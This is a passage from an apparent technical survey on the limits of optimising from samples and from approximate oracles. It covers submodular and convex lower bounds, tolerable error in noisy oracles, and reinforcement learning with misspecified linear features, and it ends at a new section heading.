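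A uniformly random set contains all 100 good elements with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the formula 1/2 + |S|/20,000 predicts the values of such sets almost perfectly. The formula is lowest for the empty set, at 1/2. The full set contains all the good elements, but its 9,900 other elements bring its value to 0.495.

For this family, an analyst can identify every good element with ten thousand samples, all chosen in advance. Each sample is the full set with a different element removed. The value rises to nearly 1 if that element is good and stays at about 0.495 otherwise.

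To prevent this, Balkanski and Singer use masks, much as in the coverage construction, so that large sets no longer reveal which elements are good. About half the elements are good, √n are bad, and the rest are masks. Their printed formula violates diminishing returns, because once a set contains all the bad elements, adding a first mask lowers its value by 1/√n while adding a second changes nothing. Adding a small amount to the value of every set that contains a mask corrects this. The amount vanishes as n grows, so the bound is unaffected. The following example includes the correction.

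Let n = 10⁸, with 50 million good elements, 10,000 bad ones and 49,990,000 masks. The values are as follows.

- A set without masks starts at 1/2. Each bad element adds 1/20,000. Each of the first 100 good elements also adds 1/20,000, but every further good element subtracts 1/10⁸.
- A set with at least one mask is worth 1.006 minus 1/10⁸ for each good or bad element it contains.

Dividing all the values by 1.006 brings them into the range from 0 to 1. Before this division, the set of all good elements has the minimum value, about 0.005.

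Good and bad elements affect a set's value equally if the set has fewer than 100 elements or contains a mask. When the masks are chosen at random, the chance that a fixed set of 100 elements contains no mask is about 8 in 10³¹, and it is smaller still for larger sets. Nearly every set therefore gives no information about which of the unmasked elements are good.

Suppose the analyst knows exactly which elements are masks but has no information separating the good from the bad. Any set with a mask has a value of at least 0.505. Without masks, a bad element raises the value 5,000 times as much as a good element lowers it, except that the first 100 good elements also raise it. Good elements outnumber bad ones by 5,000 to 1, so the expected decrease never exceeds the expected increase, however many elements the analyst takes. The expected value of any decision is therefore at least 1/2, while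 the minimum is 0.005, so the loss after division by 1.006 is at least 0.49.

The analyst has to fix the sampling distribution before seeing any values, and so without knowing the masks. As in the coverage proof, changing the order of averaging shows that some choice of masks makes almost every sample uninformative for any such distribution. Concentrating the samples on likely minimisers doesn't help, because a set fixed in advance is very unlikely to avoid all the masks unless it is small.

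Adaptive queries do help. In the example, an analyst with a value oracle can find the exact minimum in two rounds of queries. In the first round, the analyst asks for the value of each element alone, which is about 1 for a mask and just over 1/2 for anything else. In the second, the analyst removes each element in turn from the set of all unmasked elements. Removing a bad element lowers the value, and removing a good one raises it slightly. The two rounds take fewer than 200 million queries, but the sets in the second round depend on the answers from the first, so a list of sets fixed in advance would include them only by an extremely lucky guess.

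### From sets to points

The same family gives convex functions that are hard to minimise from any distribution on the cube, through a standard construction called the Lovász extension. Its value at a point x is the average value of the set of elements whose coordinates are at least t, where t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It is convex whenever the original set function is submodular. At a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1, it equals the value of the corresponding set. The two functions have the same minimum, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

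Each point x leads to a nested series of sets. In the example above, sets with fewer than 100 elements give no information about which elements are good. If the smallest set with at least 100 elements contains a mask, so do all the larger ones. A sample point is therefore informative with probability at most about 8 in 10³¹, the same bound as for a sample set. The expected value of any decision x is an average of the expected values of sets, each of which is at least 1/2, so the loss is again at least 0.49 after scaling.

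Balkanski and Singer took a different route in their convex paper. They describe the two papers as conceptually connected but technically unrelated, because the discrete counterparts of their convex functions are not even approximately submodular. According to Qian and colleagues, both families rely on a hidden partition of the coordinates. Samples reveal most of the partition, enough to predict nearly every value, but not the part that determines the minimum.

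### The cost of predicting and the cost of deciding

For the family in the convex theorem, Qian and colleagues give the number of samples that suffice for learning as

O(ε⁻⁴ δ⁻¹ (n + log(1/δ))),

where ε is the mean absolute error and δ is the probability of failure. The O hides a constant factor. If we ignore it and take ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 million samples for n = 50 and about 10 million for n = 100. Doubling the dimension roughly doubles the cost of prediction. An exponential cost of the form 2^(cn) behaves quite differently, because doubling n squares it, whatever the constant c.

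The two sample requirements are compatible because a good decision may need an ε that is exponentially small in n. In the example with 50 coordinates, a learner is guaranteed to tell f and g apart only if ε is below 2⁻⁵¹, which makes the factor ε⁻⁴ greater than 2²⁰⁴.

The submodular family allows a direct comparison. Each element is good, bad or a mask, so there are at most 3ⁿ functions in the family. Since errors are at most 1, a function with a mean error above ε must be wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For a learner with unlimited computing, the counting argument used earlier for coverage functions therefore gives

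(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

samples as enough, under any distribution. For n = 10⁸ and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 11 billion. By contrast, if the masks are random, even 10²⁷ samples have less than one chance in a thousand of including an informative set. An analyst could have 10¹⁶ times as much data as prediction requires and still be unable to guarantee a better decision than one made without data.

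Balkanski and Singer also give an efficient learner, so the gap doesn't depend on giving the learner unlimited computing power. For each function in the family, one of three linear formulas gives the value of a set, depending on whether the set contains a mask and how many good elements it has. The learner trains a classifier to predict which formula applies to a set and fits the formulas by linear regression. According to Qian and colleagues, it needs O(n³ + n² log(2n/δ)/ε²) samples, which is more than the counting argument requires but still polynomial.

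### Exponential and superpolynomial bounds

The lower bounds differ in strength. Balkanski and Singer describe the number of samples needed to minimise a convex function as exponential in the dimension. Qian and colleagues' version of the same theorem shows only that polynomially many samples are not enough. This is a weaker statement, because some functions, such as n^(log n), outgrow every polynomial without being exponential.

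The main submodular theorem likewise states that polynomially many samples are not enough, and its proof shows that any number below e^(Ω(n^(1/4))) fails. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. If we take the hidden constant to be 1, e^(n^(1/4)) is only about 24 at n = 100, and it doesn't overtake n³ until n is above four million. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to a problem with a hundred elements, which is why the example above used 10⁸. The same bound holds for the convex functions obtained through the Lovász extension. The coverage theorem rules out only polynomially many samples. The claim about the constrained convex problem in the first version of Balkanski and colleagues' paper has the same limit, and it applies only to uniform sampling.

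These bounds all concern the worst function in a class. The reviewer quoted earlier also asked when anyone learns a submodular function from sets paired with their values. In computer vision, which the reviewer suggested might be the main field to use submodular minimisation, the training data are usually instances that should have low values under the learned function. These instances are examples of good decisions, so a theorem about sets and their values doesn't show how well such training works.

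Balkanski and Singer also identify combinations of function classes and distributions for which the number of samples needed to minimise a convex function is polynomial in n. For example, the values at n + 1 points determine a linear function, provided the points don't all lie in one hyperplane, and each coordinate of the minimiser is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its coefficient. A convex quadratic function has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, so 1,326 points in general position are enough in 50 dimensions. In both classes, samples taken far from the minimum determine the function near it. This assumes exact values, and Singer and Vondrák study convex minimisation when the values are slightly wrong.

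## Small errors in every evaluation

Adaptive queries defeat the constructions of the last two sections if the answers are exact. Answers from a learned model or a rough simulation are usually a little wrong, and Singer and Vondrák ask whether convex optimisation is still possible with such errors. They define two kinds of erroneous oracle. An absolute ε-erroneous oracle returns a number between f(x) − ε and f(x) + ε at every point x, and a relative ε-erroneous oracle returns one between (1 − ε)f(x) and (1 + ε)f(x). Repeating a query gives the same answer.

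The errors may form any pattern within these limits, including the one that misleads the optimiser most. Singer and Vondrák use "noise" only for random errors that are independent from point to point, which an optimiser can average away. They study the worst case partly because fitting a model to data can introduce a bias that never vanishes.

### Four lower bounds

The table lists the guarantees that no algorithm can achieve with a subexponential number of queries. A polytope is a region bounded by linear constraints, and δ is any small positive constant.

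| Problem | Error in each answer | Guarantee out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise a convex function on the cube | absolute, n^(−1/2+δ) | a value within 1/2 − δ of the minimum |
| Maximise a concave function on the cube | relative, any constant ε | more than 1/2 + ε of the maximum |
| Minimise a convex function on a polytope | relative, any constant ε | any finite multiple of the minimum |
| Maximise a concave function on a polytope | relative, any constant ε | more than about n^(−1/2+δ) of the maximum |

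On the cube, querying the oracle guarantees little more than choosing the centre without any queries. As the previous section showed, the value at the centre is within 1/2 of the minimum for a convex function with values between 0 and 1. By the same midpoint argument, it is at least half the maximum for a nonnegative concave function. Singer and Vondrák prove a similar result for dividing n items among k agents. Giving every agent an equal share of every item secures 1/k of the maximum without any queries. With 100,000 items, ten agents and relative errors of about ten per cent, 17 million queries cannot guarantee more than 11 per cent of the maximum.

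All these proofs use functions that are linear apart from an added constant. Without the constant, relative error does little harm. If f(x) is a sum of terms cᵢxᵢ with nonnegative coefficients, querying the point where xᵢ is 1 and every other coordinate is 0 gives cᵢ to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The analyst can then optimise the estimated function. This method fails when the constant is large, because an error of a few per cent of the constant can be far bigger than the effect of any single coordinate.

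### A linear function that looks flat

The proof of the cube result begins by splitting the n coordinates at random into two halves, A and B. The objective is

f(x) = 1/2 + (1/n)(sum of x over A − sum of x over B).

The function's minimum is 0, reached when every coordinate in B is 1 and every coordinate in A is 0. The oracle returns 1/2 whenever the two sums differ by at most εn/2, and the true value otherwise. Its error is therefore at most ε/2, which is half of what is allowed.

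Take n = 100,000 and ε = 0.1. The oracle then returns 1/2 unless the two sums differ by more than 5,000. Suppose the analyst queries a point with 50,000 coordinates at 1 and the rest at 0. The random split puts about half of the ones in A and half in B, and the two sums typically differ by only about 160. For any point fixed before the split, a standard tail inequality (a Chernoff bound) shows that the chance of an answer other than 1/2 is less than

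2 exp(−ε²n/24),

where exp(y) means e^y, with e ≈ 2.718. In the example this is less than 2 in 10¹⁸.

An adaptive algorithm can use earlier answers to choose its next query. But if the algorithm is deterministic and every answer so far is 1/2, its next query is the same whatever the split. The queries it makes while every answer is 1/2 therefore form a list fixed in advance, with its final decision as one more point. Adding up the probabilities for exp(ε²n/48) queries gives a probability of at most about 2 exp(−ε²n/48) that any answer differs from 1/2. If the algorithm makes random choices, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices.

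At n = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, exp(ε²n/48) is about 1.1 billion. After that many queries, the algorithm has almost certainly received only the answer 1/2, and its decision has a value of at least 0.45, when the minimum is 0. The centre of the cube has a value of 0.5, so a billion queries improve on it by at most 0.05.

The exponent depends on ε²n, so an error ten times smaller has the same effect only in a dimension a hundred times larger. At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is exp(0.21), or about 1.2 queries, which is too small to rule anything out. The bound is this weak partly because the proof's constants are loose. If the oracle uses its full allowance and returns 1/2 whenever the sums differ by at most εn = 100, a sharper inequality for sampling without replacement puts the chance of any other answer below 5 in a billion. A million queries would then very probably all return 1/2, leaving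 a decision worth at least 0.4.

The construction fails in 100 dimensions. If the analyst sets a random half of the coordinates to 1, the answer differs from 1/2 for nearly three per cent of queries. One such query is enough to solve the problem, because changing its coordinates one at a time shows which of the construction's two halves each coordinate belongs to.

### A minimum of zero

Small errors can make an optimiser do arbitrarily badly, in the sense that the ratio of the value it obtains to the minimum has no upper limit (third row of the table).

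A simplified version of the proof has 100 million coordinates between 0 and 1, whose sum may not exceed one million. A random set H contains one million of them. The objective is

f(x) = 1 − (sum of x over H) / 1,000,000,

which is 0 when the analyst spends the whole budget on H. The oracle returns 1 whenever the true value is at least 0.95, and the true value otherwise. Its relative error is never more than about five per cent.

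Since H holds one per cent of the coordinates, a feasible query fixed in advance puts on average at most 10,000 of its budget there, so its true value is about 0.99. The answer differs from 1 only if the query puts more than 50,000 on H, which has probability below exp(−40,000). Any practical number of queries will therefore almost certainly all return 1. The final decision has a value of at least 0.95 and the minimum is 0, so the decision's value exceeds every finite multiple of the minimum.

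The ratio is infinite only because the minimum is exactly 0. Adding 0.001 to the objective makes the ratio about 1,000, and it grows without limit as the added amount shrinks. The loss never exceeds 1, because all feasible values lie between 0 and 1.

Singer and Vondrák's proof allows queries anywhere in the cube, including at points that exceed the budget, and some of these can reveal H. At the point where every coordinate but one is 1, f is one millionth if the remaining coordinate is in H and 0 if it is not. Relative error cannot turn 0 into a positive value, so 100 million queries of this kind would reveal H. Adding one millionth of the excess over the budget to f prevents this and leaves every feasible value unchanged.

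### Reading the surrogate instead of querying it

In the cube example, the surrogate's value is 0 at the true minimiser and higher everywhere else, so an exact search would find the best decision with no loss. The 2ε bound from the first section covers every other surrogate with absolute errors of at most ε.

The theorems limit only what can be found by querying the model, but the owner of a learned model can usually read its weights too. In the cube example, anyone who reads the surrogate's formula can see A and B and set the coordinates accordingly. The theorems do not rule out finding a good decision in a real model by analysing its formula, but success is not guaranteed, because the formula may be intractable to optimise.

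The surrogate is constant around almost every point the algorithm queries, so its gradient there is zero and computing it gives the algorithm no direction to search.

The pattern of the errors matters too. Singer and Vondrák note that if the erroneous function is itself convex, the analyst can minimise it directly and lose little. In the cube example, a fitted linear model could have errors just as large and still be easy to minimise. The theorem shows that an accurate surrogate can be hard to minimise, but it does not imply that most are.

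### How small the errors must be

Suppose the analyst is willing to accept a loss of λ. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) shows that polynomially many queries are enough to keep the loss within λ when every error is at most λ/n. The method moves a point around at random, visiting x with probability proportional to exp(−F(x)/T), where F is the function with errors and T is a "temperature" that is gradually lowered. At a low temperature, the point spends most of its time where F is small. Unlike gradient descent, this method does not get stuck in the local minima that the errors create.

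The final temperature determines how much error is tolerable. For an exactly convex function, the value at a point drawn at temperature T is on average at most (n + 1)T above the minimum, so to get within λ of the minimum, T must fall to about λ/n. An error of ε changes exp(−F(x)/T) by a factor of at most exp(ε/T). When ε is λ/n, this factor is at most e, and the random walk still works. With a constant error, the factor would be exponential in n.

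In n dimensions, the method needs about n^4.5 queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the product of n³ steps per sample, n parallel walks and √n temperatures. For 100 dimensions, that is about a billion queries.

Belloni and colleagues also consider errors that shrink towards the optimum. If the function is strongly convex, a decision with a small loss must be close to the optimum. The algorithm can then restrict its search to a smaller region, where the errors are smaller, and repeat this until the region stops shrinking. A surrogate trained mostly on ordinary options may instead have its largest errors near the optimum.

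Errors of λ/n are tolerable and errors of about 1/√n are not, at least if the analyst wants a loss well below 1/2. Li and Risteski, in *Algorithms and matching lower bounds for approximately-convex optimization*, presented in 2016, close most of this gap. They consider Lipschitz functions with constant 1 on a set of diameter 1. The largest tolerable error is then of order

max(λ²/√n, λ/n),

up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0001, which is a thousandth of the accuracy wanted. The term λ/n takes over when λ is below 1/√n.

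The algorithm estimates a downhill direction by averaging evaluations on a small sphere around the current point, with radius r proportional to λ. A random direction on the sphere is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the minimiser, with an overlap of only about 1/√n, so errors of size ε can distort the estimated progress by at most about ε√n/r. The true progress is of order λ, so the method works when ε√n/λ is small compared with λ, which gives the term λ²/√n.

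The algorithm requires a set whose boundary curves smoothly, such as a ball. On a set with corners, the simpler form of the guarantee compares the result only with points at least λ from the boundary. The constants in both results are also poor. At n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, the proof guarantees success only for errors below about 6 billionths, while the impossibility theorem applies only to errors above 2, which is more than the function's range. The results show how the tolerable error scales, but not how large it is in a problem like this one.

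Larger errors are tolerable when the function is smoother. In *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) study strongly convex functions whose higher derivatives also change slowly. In one of their cases, the second derivative changes at a limited rate, and the tolerable adversarial error is of order λ^(3/4)/√n when the other constants are 1. For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, roughly 300 times what Li and Risteski's formula allows for functions that may have kinks.

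Loginov and colleagues also consider a systematic error that changes by at most M times the distance moved. The tolerable M then does not depend on the dimension n. If f is α-strongly convex, it is of order √(αλ).

To see why M cannot be much larger, suppose the oracle returns (α/2)‖x‖². The true function could be this plus or minus a linear term of slope M in some direction. The two minimisers then lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance M/α. Any decision is at least M/α from one of them, and if that one is the true minimiser, its loss is at least M²/(2α). With α = 1 and M = 0.1, the unavoidable loss is 0.005, although the oracle's error may reach 0.1 at a distance of 1 from the origin.

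This loss is small, but neither more queries nor full knowledge of the surrogate can remove it, because the two true functions give the same surrogate. In the cube example, errors of similar size cause a loss of almost half the range, because they cancel the slope of the objective wherever the optimiser is likely to query.

### Adversarial errors in set functions

In *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024, first version 2016), Horel and Singer call a function F ε-approximately submodular if there is a submodular function f such that F(S) lies between (1 − ε)f(S) and (1 + ε)f(S) for every set S. Evaluating a submodular function through a relative ε-erroneous oracle produces such a function, as do some methods of learning and sketching.

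With a coverage function, an error of ten per cent can hide nearly all the value. Suppose there are 100 million elements and a decision can contain at most k = 1,000,000 of them. Every element covers the same block of items, worth 10,000 in total. Each of the one million elements in a random set H also covers one item of its own, worth 1. A nonempty set S is then worth 10,000 plus the number of its elements in H. The best decision is H, worth 1,010,000.

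The oracle returns 10,000 + |S|/100, which depends only on the size of S, whenever that is within ten per cent of the true value. It is always close enough for sets of up to 1,000 elements, because the shared block makes up most of their value, and for larger sets because almost exactly one per cent of any fixed large set falls in H. The chance that a fixed query reveals more than the size of S is below 1 in 10⁶⁰. An optimiser that learns nothing about H chooses a set worth about 20,000, or two per cent of the best. With exact values, querying single elements would reveal H, since members of H are worth 10,001 and the others 10,000.

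In general, Horel and Singer prove that for any constant β between 0 and 1/2, errors of n^(−1/2+β) rule out a constant approximation ratio for monotone submodular functions, unless the number of queries is exponential in a power of n. For coverage functions they prove the same at errors of n^(−1/3+β). If the error is a constant, Hassidim and Singer (2016), in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, show that no feasible algorithm for monotone submodular functions can guarantee a ratio much better than 1/√n. A crude method achieves about that ratio: divide the elements into √n blocks of √n elements each, and choose the block with the highest reported value. (This assumes that k is at least √n. For smaller k, blocks of k elements give about 1/k.)

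The greedy algorithm is more fragile than these bounds suggest. Suppose there are 50 elements worth 2 each, many ordinary elements worth 1 and many nearly worthless ones, and the value of a set is the sum of the values of its elements. Let k be 1,050. The greedy algorithm first takes the 50 best elements, which are worth 100 in total. Suppose that from then on the oracle leaves out the contribution of an ordinary element whenever it is the only ordinary element in the set. The error is less than one per cent, but each ordinary element now appears to add nothing, so the algorithm picks the nearly worthless ones instead. It finishes with a value of about 100 when 1,100 was available. (Horel and Singer's printed example omits the contribution only immediately after the 50 best elements, so the algorithm would recover at the next step.) Querying each element alone and taking the top 1,050 would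 be nearly optimal here.

Errors that are small compared with 1/k do little harm. For k = 50, Horel and Singer's formula guarantees the greedy algorithm about 62 per cent of the best value when each error is at most 0.02 per cent. The guarantee falls to 31 per cent when errors can reach 1 per cent, and to 4 per cent when they can reach 10 per cent. The hard examples have k close to n, so the greedy algorithm can fail for errors between about 1/n and 1/√n, but these results do not rule out a better algorithm in that range.

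Low curvature also helps, because the function is then nearly additive. With curvature c, choosing the k elements with the highest reported individual values guarantees

(1 − c) · ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))²

of the best value. For c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is about a third. In the coverage example, an element outside H adds nothing to a set that already contains another element. The curvature is therefore 1, and the guarantee disappears.

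### Why independent noise does less harm

Suppose the oracle for the linear function on the cube makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With n = 100,000, each coordinate changes the value by only 1/100,000. The analyst can still estimate a coordinate's effect by querying random corners and comparing the average answer where the coordinate is 1 with the average where it is 0. After 1.6 billion queries, the estimates have the right sign for about 98 per cent of the coordinates. The resulting decision has a value of about 0.02, close to the minimum of 0.

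At this dimension the method needs slightly more queries than the adversarial bound rules out. If n doubles, the method needs four times as many queries, or 6.4 billion, to do equally well, while the adversarial bound rises to more than 10¹⁸. Comparing averages fails against the adversarial oracle because nearly every answer is 1/2 on both sides. Independent errors cancel one another, but the adversarial oracle's errors depend on the true values and cancel the differences between them.

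Choosing sets is harder still if the noise is persistent, so that repeating a query returns the same wrong answer. Hassidim and Singer study a model in which the oracle multiplies each f(S) by a random factor, drawn independently for each set and then fixed. The greedy algorithm fails even when the factors stay close to 1. If the current set is worth 1,000 and the noise is ten per cent, the noise hides the difference between an element that adds 1 and one that adds 5, and the algorithm picks whichever set happens to have a high factor.

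Hassidim and Singer reduce the noise by averaging over neighbouring sets. Their algorithm sets aside a small group of elements, H. To judge a candidate element, it adds the candidate to the current set together with each subset of H, and averages the answers. If H has 20 elements, this gives 1,048,576 different sets with independent errors, so noise of ten per cent shrinks to about 0.01 per cent. The averaged function is still submodular, and choosing elements greedily by the average works almost as well as if the values were exact. With further refinements, they obtain a ratio arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e, the best possible for exact values, for every k above 2, provided that n is large enough. For k = 1, no algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/2.

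Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise*, extend this to a wider range of problems. They draw the group H at random and average over its subsets of one fixed size. With high probability, the averages are accurate for every set outside H simultaneously. Any algorithm that tolerates small adversarial errors can use them in place of exact values and keep nearly all of its guarantee. This gives a ratio of 1 − 1/e under matroid constraints, which include limits on how many elements a decision may take from each of several categories. The best earlier ratio for general matroids was half that. For submodular functions that may fall as elements are added, the method gives 1/e under matroid constraints and 1/2 with no constraint.

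These guarantees are for large problems. With 1,000 elements, random factors between 0 and 2, and a target accuracy of one per cent of the maximum, the conditions in Bhawalkar and colleagues' main lemma require more than 300 million evaluations for each average. They also require a group H of 961 elements, which would leave only 39 to choose from.

Independence is a strong assumption for a learned model, which is likely to make similar errors on similar options. When k is large, Hassidim and Singer's guarantee still holds if errors are arbitrarily correlated between sets that differ in up to about √k elements, as long as the errors on more distant sets are independent. It fails when a single element can cause an error in every set that contains it. In their example, a set is worth as much as its best element, one element is worth a very large amount M, and all the others are worth 1, but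 the oracle returns 1 for every set. A model that has never learned the value of that one element would likewise underrate every set that contains it, and averaging over neighbouring sets would not help. An optimiser can only guess, which finds the valuable element with probability 1/n when k is 1.

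## Sequential decisions with approximate value functions

So far, the optimiser has made only one decision. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. At every step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process (MDP). One run through all the steps is a trajectory, and the number of steps is the horizon, H. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A policy's value function Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the best policy's value function could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

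Most interesting problems have too many states to list, so analysts fit an approximation to the value function. In the simplest kind, a known function φ maps each state s and action a to d numbers, called features, and the predicted value is their weighted sum θ·φ(s, a), with weights θ. The features may come from the last layer of a neural network. The relevant dimension is now d, the number of weights to learn.

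How hard it is to make good sequential decisions with approximate value functions depends on how the agent gets its data. The agent may have to start each trajectory from the same initial state. It may have a simulator that it can query about any action in any state, much like a value oracle. Or it may have only a fixed set of records.

### A prize at the bottom of a tree

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider features that represent values well but not perfectly. They assume that, for every policy, some linear function of the features is within δ of the value function at every state and action. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1. To find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9, an algorithm may still need a number of trajectories of the order of the smallest of

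|S|, 2^H and exp(dδ²/16),

where |S| is the number of states. In the construction |S| is itself about 2^H, so the exponent is the smaller of the horizon and the dimension, with the dimension scaled down by δ²/16. The horizon is the smaller of the two once δ exceeds a constant times √(H/d), which is a small error when there are many features.

The environment is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. With 50 steps there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, endpoints. One endpoint gives a reward of 1, and there is no other reward in the tree. Even with a complete map of the tree, the agent has to try the endpoints one at a time. If the reward is at a random endpoint, a billion trajectories have less than one chance in a million of finding it.

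The features rely on the fact that a d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors, even though at most d can be exactly perpendicular. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) state in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that if d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε², there are k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −ε and ε. For k = 2⁵⁰ and ε = 0.1, about 27,700 dimensions are enough.

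Each move at a given level of the tree gets its own vector from such a collection. The best policy's values at that level can be represented by setting θ to the vector of the one move that leads towards the prize. The prediction for that move is then 1, which is correct, and the predictions for all other moves, which are worth 0, lie between −0.1 and 0.1. For a policy that reaches the prize only some of the time, a shorter θ in the same direction works equally well.

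Good weights therefore exist, but the agent can't find them without finding the prize. If the values were exactly linear, the reward at each losing endpoint would be its small inner product with θ, and about 27,700 of these rewards would be enough to solve for θ. A misspecification of 0.1 allows all of them to be 0. In the cube example of the previous section, the oracle's errors hid the slope of a linear objective. Here the agent sees exact rewards, but they are the same at every losing endpoint, and only the unknown linear approximation varies.

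As in the earlier constructions, prediction is easy. A model that predicts 0 for every endpoint is wrong about one endpoint in 10¹⁵. Lattimore and colleagues note that under standard conditions, linear regression on N random samples has a mean squared error of order d/N + ε². The ε² term, which comes from misspecification, does not grow with d.

Random vectors of length 1 very probably have the required property, so Du and colleagues conclude that almost any features make the tree hard. But the tree is an extreme environment, because a failed trajectory provides no information about how close it came to succeeding. They suggest that extra assumptions, such as ones about the rewards, could be crucial.

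Features that represent the best policy exactly, instead of its values, don't help either. In the tree, a single feature that is +1 for left and −1 for right is enough to do this, and the best policy is then a list of 50 signs. Du and colleagues prove that even if the best action's linear score always exceeds the others by a fixed margin, the agent may need on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) trajectories, which is again exponential in the smaller of the horizon H and the dimension d. One expert demonstration would reveal all 50 signs, and in general, when the best policy is linear, an agent that can imitate an expert needs only polynomially many samples.

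### Accepting a larger loss

Lattimore and colleagues show that the number of samples needed becomes polynomial if the analyst accepts a loss of about √d times the misspecification, where d is the number of features. They begin with a single choice among k actions whose rewards are within ε of a linear function of the features. The analyst queries about 4d ln ln d of the actions, fits the function's coefficients θ by weighted least squares, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

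The analyst has to select the queries carefully. The prediction for any action is a weighted sum of the measured rewards, so errors of ε in those rewards can shift it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the measured actions have similar features, the weights for a very different action can be huge. A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz on the design of experiments leads to a selection for which this sum is at most √(2d) for every action. All predictions are then within

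e = ε(1 + √(2d))

of the truth. By the 2e bound from the first section, the chosen action is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.001. The method then guarantees a loss of at most about 0.285 after about 89,000 queries, however many actions there are. A loss below 0.005 would still be five times the misspecification, but for some sets of features it requires at least

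½ exp((9,999/8) × (0.001/0.005)²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹

queries. The same formula gives about 134,000 queries for a loss below 0.01, and only 11 for a loss below 0.02. The results therefore say little about the cost of a loss between 0.01 and 0.28 in this example. As d grows, the change from exponential to polynomial cost happens at a loss of order ε√d. In the tree, ε√d is about 17, while the best possible reward is 1, so the guarantee is worthless there.

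For reinforcement learning with a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues repeat this procedure for a series of policies. They simulate the current policy from a few well-chosen states and actions, fit its value function by least squares, and then switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state. They use a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. If the features represent the values of all policies to within ε, the final loss is of order

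ε√d/(1 − γ)²,

and the number of simulated steps is of order d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the first formula gives a loss of 1, when the best possible total is 10. The second gives 10¹² steps, so a polynomial cost can still be a large one.

Later work on single choices also uses the √d trade-off. *Interactive Machine Learning* starts from it to decide how many features to use, since extra features reduce the misspecification but raise √d. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) gives a method for finding every near-best action. Its guarantee holds only if the misspecification is below the gap divided by 2√d, where the gap is the smallest distance between any action's value and the cut-off for being near-best. With 10,000 features and a gap of 0.1, the misspecification must be below 0.0005.

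### When the best values are exactly linear

With no misspecification, a single choice is easy, because observations of d actions with linearly independent features determine θ. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that a sequence of choices can still be hard, even with a simulator. The paper assumes that the optimal policy's value function is exactly linear in the features, but not that other policies' value functions are. A planner may then need at least min(e^(Ω(d)), Ω(2^H)) queries, which is exponential in the smaller of the dimension d and the horizon H. With discounting there is no fixed horizon, and the bound is e^(Ω(d)).

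Their proof also uses nearly perpendicular vectors, but noise hides the information. In an example with 20 steps, about 24,000 features and 10¹³ actions, the same secret action is best in every state. Taking it gives a reward immediately and ends the game. Other actions give no reward before the last step, and the game continues unless the planner repeats an action. The secret action's reward is about 0.39 at the first step and at most 0.09 at the second, and it then falls by a factor of roughly 4.5 per step.

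For the values to be exactly linear, the other actions must have small expected rewards at the last step, and these must depend on θ. The environment gives them as rare rewards of 1, each with a probability of at most 3 in 10¹⁴. A planner can identify the secret action only by happening to try it or by seeing these rare rewards. The explicit bound in the proof implies that a planner needs at least 700 billion queries on average to identify the action with a probability of about 0.7.

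If the last step paid the expected rewards themselves, without noise, about 24,000 queries would determine θ. Weisz and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Wen and Van Roy: when rewards and transitions are deterministic and the best values are exactly linear, an agent can learn while choosing suboptimal actions at most d times. Several other assumptions also remove the barrier:

- The features represent the values of every policy, and the planner has a simulator, as in Lattimore and colleagues' result.
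- Rewards are linear in the features, and the transition probabilities form a matrix of low rank.
- The feature vectors of polynomially many states and actions surround all the others, so that each of the others is a weighted average of them.

A short horizon also reduces the number of queries needed. Weisz and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries for a loss of δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so for two steps the number grows only as d³.

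The construction needs exponentially many actions, but *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) shows that planning remains intractable when the number of actions is polynomial in d and H. Another possible remedy is a clear gap between the best action and the next best in every state. In Weisz and colleagues' example, this gap becomes very small towards the end of the game. Du and colleagues show that with a sufficiently large gap, a planner with a simulator needs only polynomially many samples. They left open whether the same is true for an agent that has to start every trajectory at the beginning, and *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that it is not, by proving another exponential lower bound.

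### Learning from fixed data

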